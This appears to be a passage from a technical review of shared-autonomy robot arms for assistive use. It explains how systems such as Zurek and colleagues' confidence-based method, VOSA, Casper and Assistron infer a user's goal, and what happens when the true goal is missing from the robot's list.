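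A screen showing 89 per cent for the cup would at least let the user see that the robot is wrong. But they can't do much to correct it, because pushing away from the cup only raises the probability the robot assigns to the tissue. With two goals on the list, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, however badly both fit.

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user trying to open a drawer with a robot arm that considers only a notepad and some tape as possible goals. The robot mistakes the user's first movements for a reach towards the notepad and starts to help. When the user turns towards the drawer, the user's and robot's commands conflict and the arm gets stuck.

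### Checking whether any goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use the information that rescaling discards. Most systems fix β, the constant in the noisily rational user model, in advance, but their robot estimates a separate β for each goal from the user's behaviour. The estimate measures how well the person would be steering if they wanted that goal. If it is low for every goal on the list, the person probably wants something else.

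For each goal, the robot works out how much cost the user has wasted:

waste = cost so far + lowest cost of finishing − lowest cost of the whole task

For a goal that is simply a place, the cost adds up the arm's distance from it at every step. The estimate is then

β = (t × k) / [2 × (λ + waste)]

where t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions of the robot's movement, and λ is a constant that keeps β finite when the user steers perfectly. Because t is on top, a long reach doesn't count against the user just for being long.

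Converted to the robot's share of control, their blending rule is

α = 1 − 1/β if β is above 1, and 0 otherwise

In an example with made-up numbers, there are ten steps in three dimensions and λ is 1. A user who wants the cup might have wasted 2 units of cost, so β is 5 and the robot's share of control is 0.8. A user heading for the spoon might have wasted 29 units if the goal were the cup and 59 if it were the tissue. β is then estimated at 0.5 for the cup and 0.25 for the tissue, so the user has full control, even though the cup is still the best guess among the goals the robot considers.

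If β falls below a threshold for every goal, the robot treats the user's goal as missing and asks for demonstrations. It learns a cost function for the new task from these demonstrations and adds the task to its list of goals. The new goal can be a place or a skill, such as pouring.

### Tests on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues first tried this with an expert steering a simulated JACO arm from a keyboard. When the expert moved the arm to a listed goal, the robot's confidence in that goal grew and so did its share of control. When the expert moved to an unlisted goal, or poured out a cup at an unlisted place, the robot's confidence in both listed goals stayed low and it did not alter the expert's steering.

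The comparison method was ordinary blending, in which the robot's share of control depends on how near the arm is to the predicted goal. The path to the unlisted goal passed close to a listed one, so the blending robot took over and pulled the arm towards the listed goal. A rule based on belief would have done worse, because on an ideal path to the unlisted goal the belief in one listed goal quickly went to 1, which would have left the user with no control.

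Eleven people then used the simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out a study on a real one. On the two unlisted tasks, they pressed significantly fewer keys and kept closer to the intended path than with ordinary blending. Their results were about the same as with no help, which is the most one could expect when the robot leaves control to the user.

Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each new task, after which the robot's help reduced key presses on both tasks compared with no assistance. It also made pouring more efficient, but it didn't make the simple reach more accurate. Five demonstrations are a lot for someone who tires quickly at a joystick, unless the robot can learn from tasks they would have done anyway.

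A robot that infers the wrong goal can still score well on smoothness. Ordinary blending produced the smoothest movement on the pouring task, apparently because it steered people to the wrong place and stopped them from pouring.

### Why has the robot stopped helping?

When the robot's share of control falls to zero, the arm goes back to following the user's key presses. This is an indirect mode change, and Zurek and colleagues describe no signal for it. The user would learn from the request for demonstrations that something is missing, but not when the help stopped.

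The user also needs to know why the robot has stopped helping. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could mistake very erratic steering towards a listed goal for steering towards a new one. A person with a tremor might therefore lose the robot's help with the cup, and the arm would behave exactly as it does when the person wants a spoon, which is not listed. Steadier steering would bring back the help with the cup, but with the spoon the user has to finish the task alone or teach it to the robot.

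Participants seem to have given the robot little credit for leaving control to them. On the unlisted tasks, they rated every method poorly for understanding them, saving effort and being useful, except the new method after it had learned the task. The low ratings are fair, since the robot hadn't understood them. But the three questions couldn't distinguish a robot that detected that its list of goals was inadequate from one that was just unhelpful.

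A display could add an entry for "something else". In the spoon example, suppose the robot starts by treating the cup, the tissue and something else as equally likely, and gives every command a probability of 0.05 if the goal is something else, the same as for random pushing. After three commands, the screen would show 93 per cent for something else, 6 for the cup and 1 for the tissue. The user would then know that pushing more clearly won't help. This doesn't solve the problem of the tremor, because an engineer still has to decide how badly someone can steer towards the cup before the robot rules it out.

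### Goals taken from a camera

Another approach is to improve the robot's list of candidate goals. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced vision-only shared autonomy (VOSA). An object detector finds the objects on the table in images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the centre of each object becomes a candidate goal. Nobody has to tell the robot which objects are there, and the list changes when someone moves them.

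The robot scores each candidate and helps towards the highest:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the joystick + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Its share of control rises with this score, to a maximum of 0.8.

Eighteen people tried VOSA on a Kinova arm. They also worked unassisted, and with a version that used the same scoring but took its list from the researchers. In one task the target stood behind two other objects, and the researchers' list left it out. Participants' average ratings for this task, out of 7, were:

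| | No help | List without the target | VOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the objective | 2.44 | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| Trustworthy | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustrating | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |

With the target missing from the robot's list, people took significantly longer and pushed significantly more than with VOSA, and did worse than with no help. Nobody preferred the robot with the incomplete list. One participant thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The robot kept switching between the two listed objects while the user tried to steer between them. Belsare and colleagues say people could finish only because the robot's share of control never exceeded 0.8.

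The researchers designed this task to make the incomplete list fail, so the result shows how much a missing goal can hurt performance, but not how often a goal will be missing. When the list was complete, VOSA was about as fast as the system that relied on it.

The robot was confident in the wrong goal even though the scores in this system don't have to add up to 1. Each score depends mostly on distance, so it stays near 0.7 right beside a listed object even if the user pushes at right angles to the object's direction. Zurek and colleagues' method might also have trouble with this layout at first, because a reach for something behind two listed objects looks much like a reach for one of them.

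VOSA's list of goals can be wrong too. The method assumes that the detector counts the objects correctly, and the researchers supplied the places where objects could go. It also treats every goal as an object to grasp, so the list leaves out goals such as pushing a cup aside.

*Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that lists possible goals using a camera above the wheelchair and needs only "left", "right" or nothing from the user. If its confidence is low, the robot can infer a "null goal" and either follow the user or hold still. The user sees the robot's guess only in the arm's movements, which come one step at a time so that a wrong one is easy to correct. Twenty-three people succeeded in 92.88 per cent of their tasks. But the robot calculates its belief by applying Bayes' rule over the listed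 goals. If low confidence means a low belief, the robot would infer the null goal when it is undecided between two objects, but not when it is 0.89 sure of the cup and the user wants an unlisted spoon.

### Goals proposed by AI models

A robot can find objects with a camera, but the user's goal may also be an action, such as pouring, opening or wiping. Several recent systems use AI models trained on large amounts of text and images to suggest what the user might be doing.

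*Casper* uses one model to list possible tasks and a second to pick the user's task from the list. Common sense helps with this choice. Because the gripper had moved close to a box of sweetener, simpler methods inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into it, while Casper chose the pan. Thirteen able-bodied people completed 88.9 per cent of tasks with Casper and 76.4 per cent unassisted.

Casper runs the second model several times and offers help only if enough answers agree, which reduced false predictions. But the model's instructions limit it to the listed tasks. If the right task isn't listed, every run could choose the same wrong one, so agreement has the same weakness as a belief whose probabilities must add up to 1. Relying on common sense also makes unusual goals harder to infer, such as pouring pasta into an empty sweetener box to store it.

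The particle filter in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* keeps rewriting the list. A language model proposes goals many times over, and the system keeps sampling until this figure reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once / all proposals)

If two of 40 proposals came up only once, coverage is 0.95. The system then drops those two, which are probably the unusual ones. After the user opens the oven, the next list might include putting food in it.

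If the user's pushes point away from what the robot would do for every goal it considers, the robot returns full control to the user, and the model takes this into account in its next proposals. The test is lenient, because a push 80 degrees off the robot's direction still counts as a fit. On a crowded table, pushes toward an unlisted goal could therefore pass by accident. The better protection is the robot's small share of control, which is only 0.1 and applies only once its belief passes 0.8.

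The system also learns new skills by recording how the user does a task, so it needs no separate demonstrations. In the scene where it started with no skills, users had to steer through the whole task the first time, but by the third attempt all of them succeeded. Casper couldn't add skills and took longer in that scene because it kept inferring goals it couldn't carry out.

The system in *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) infers the operator's goal without a list of candidates. One model uses a few camera frames of the arm to describe in text both the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and its purpose, such as "put the apple on the plate". If the operator approves the purpose, a second model carries it out.

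A robot that doesn't choose from a list of goals is still influenced by past examples. The model's descriptions of the user's purpose scored 0.90 for tasks whose wording had appeared in training and 0.72 for tasks whose wording hadn't, where 1 means an identical meaning. On a real arm, operators steered for 34.6 per cent less time with the model than when GPT-4o guessed the purpose, but that figure is rough because there were only five trials per task. Jia and colleagues say that the model lacks calibrated confidence estimates, so it can't reliably detect when its description is wrong.

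In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user says the task aloud, so the robot does not have to guess it. The robot reaches for the object by itself, then asks the user to guide the grasp or release, where such robots tend to fail.

### What the user finds out

These systems differ most in what a user can learn before a wrong guess moves the arm:

| System | What it tells the user about the goal | Confirmation | If the guess is wrong |
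|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and colleagues | Nothing, but it asks for demonstrations if no goal fits | No | The robot's share falls if the goal fits badly |
| VOSA | Nothing | No | The user pushes against a share of up to 0.8 |
| *Casper* | Speaks its guess | Yes, with a key | The user says no and keeps steering |
| *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* | Nothing | No | The user overrides a share of 0.1 |
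| Jia and colleagues | Describes the task in words | Yes | The operator doesn't approve it and keeps steering |
| Song and colleagues | The user states the goal | Not needed | The user takes over with the joystick |

Confirmation makes a missing goal much less harmful. When neither GPT model could describe a trash-sweeping task usefully in Jia and colleagues' tests, the operators did it all by hand. Without confirmation, they could have ended up struggling with the robot for control. But refusing a guess tells the robot only what the user doesn't want. Casper's models receive earlier refusals as input, so they can suggest another task, but a user whose goal is never on the list will keep refusing.

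Casper announces each handover aloud, and Assistron signals it on a screen and through the joystick. Neither signal depends on the robot identifying the goal correctly, so both still work when the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals.

If users state their goal, it doesn't have to be on the robot's list, as long as the robot can carry out the request. Stating the goal is also more worth the effort when it is missing from the list, because wrong guesses are then more common and have worse consequences. However, Belsare and colleagues point out that many disabled users can't use speech as an interface. For them, the alternative may be a robot that guesses, offers "something else" as an answer and lets them steer when they choose it.
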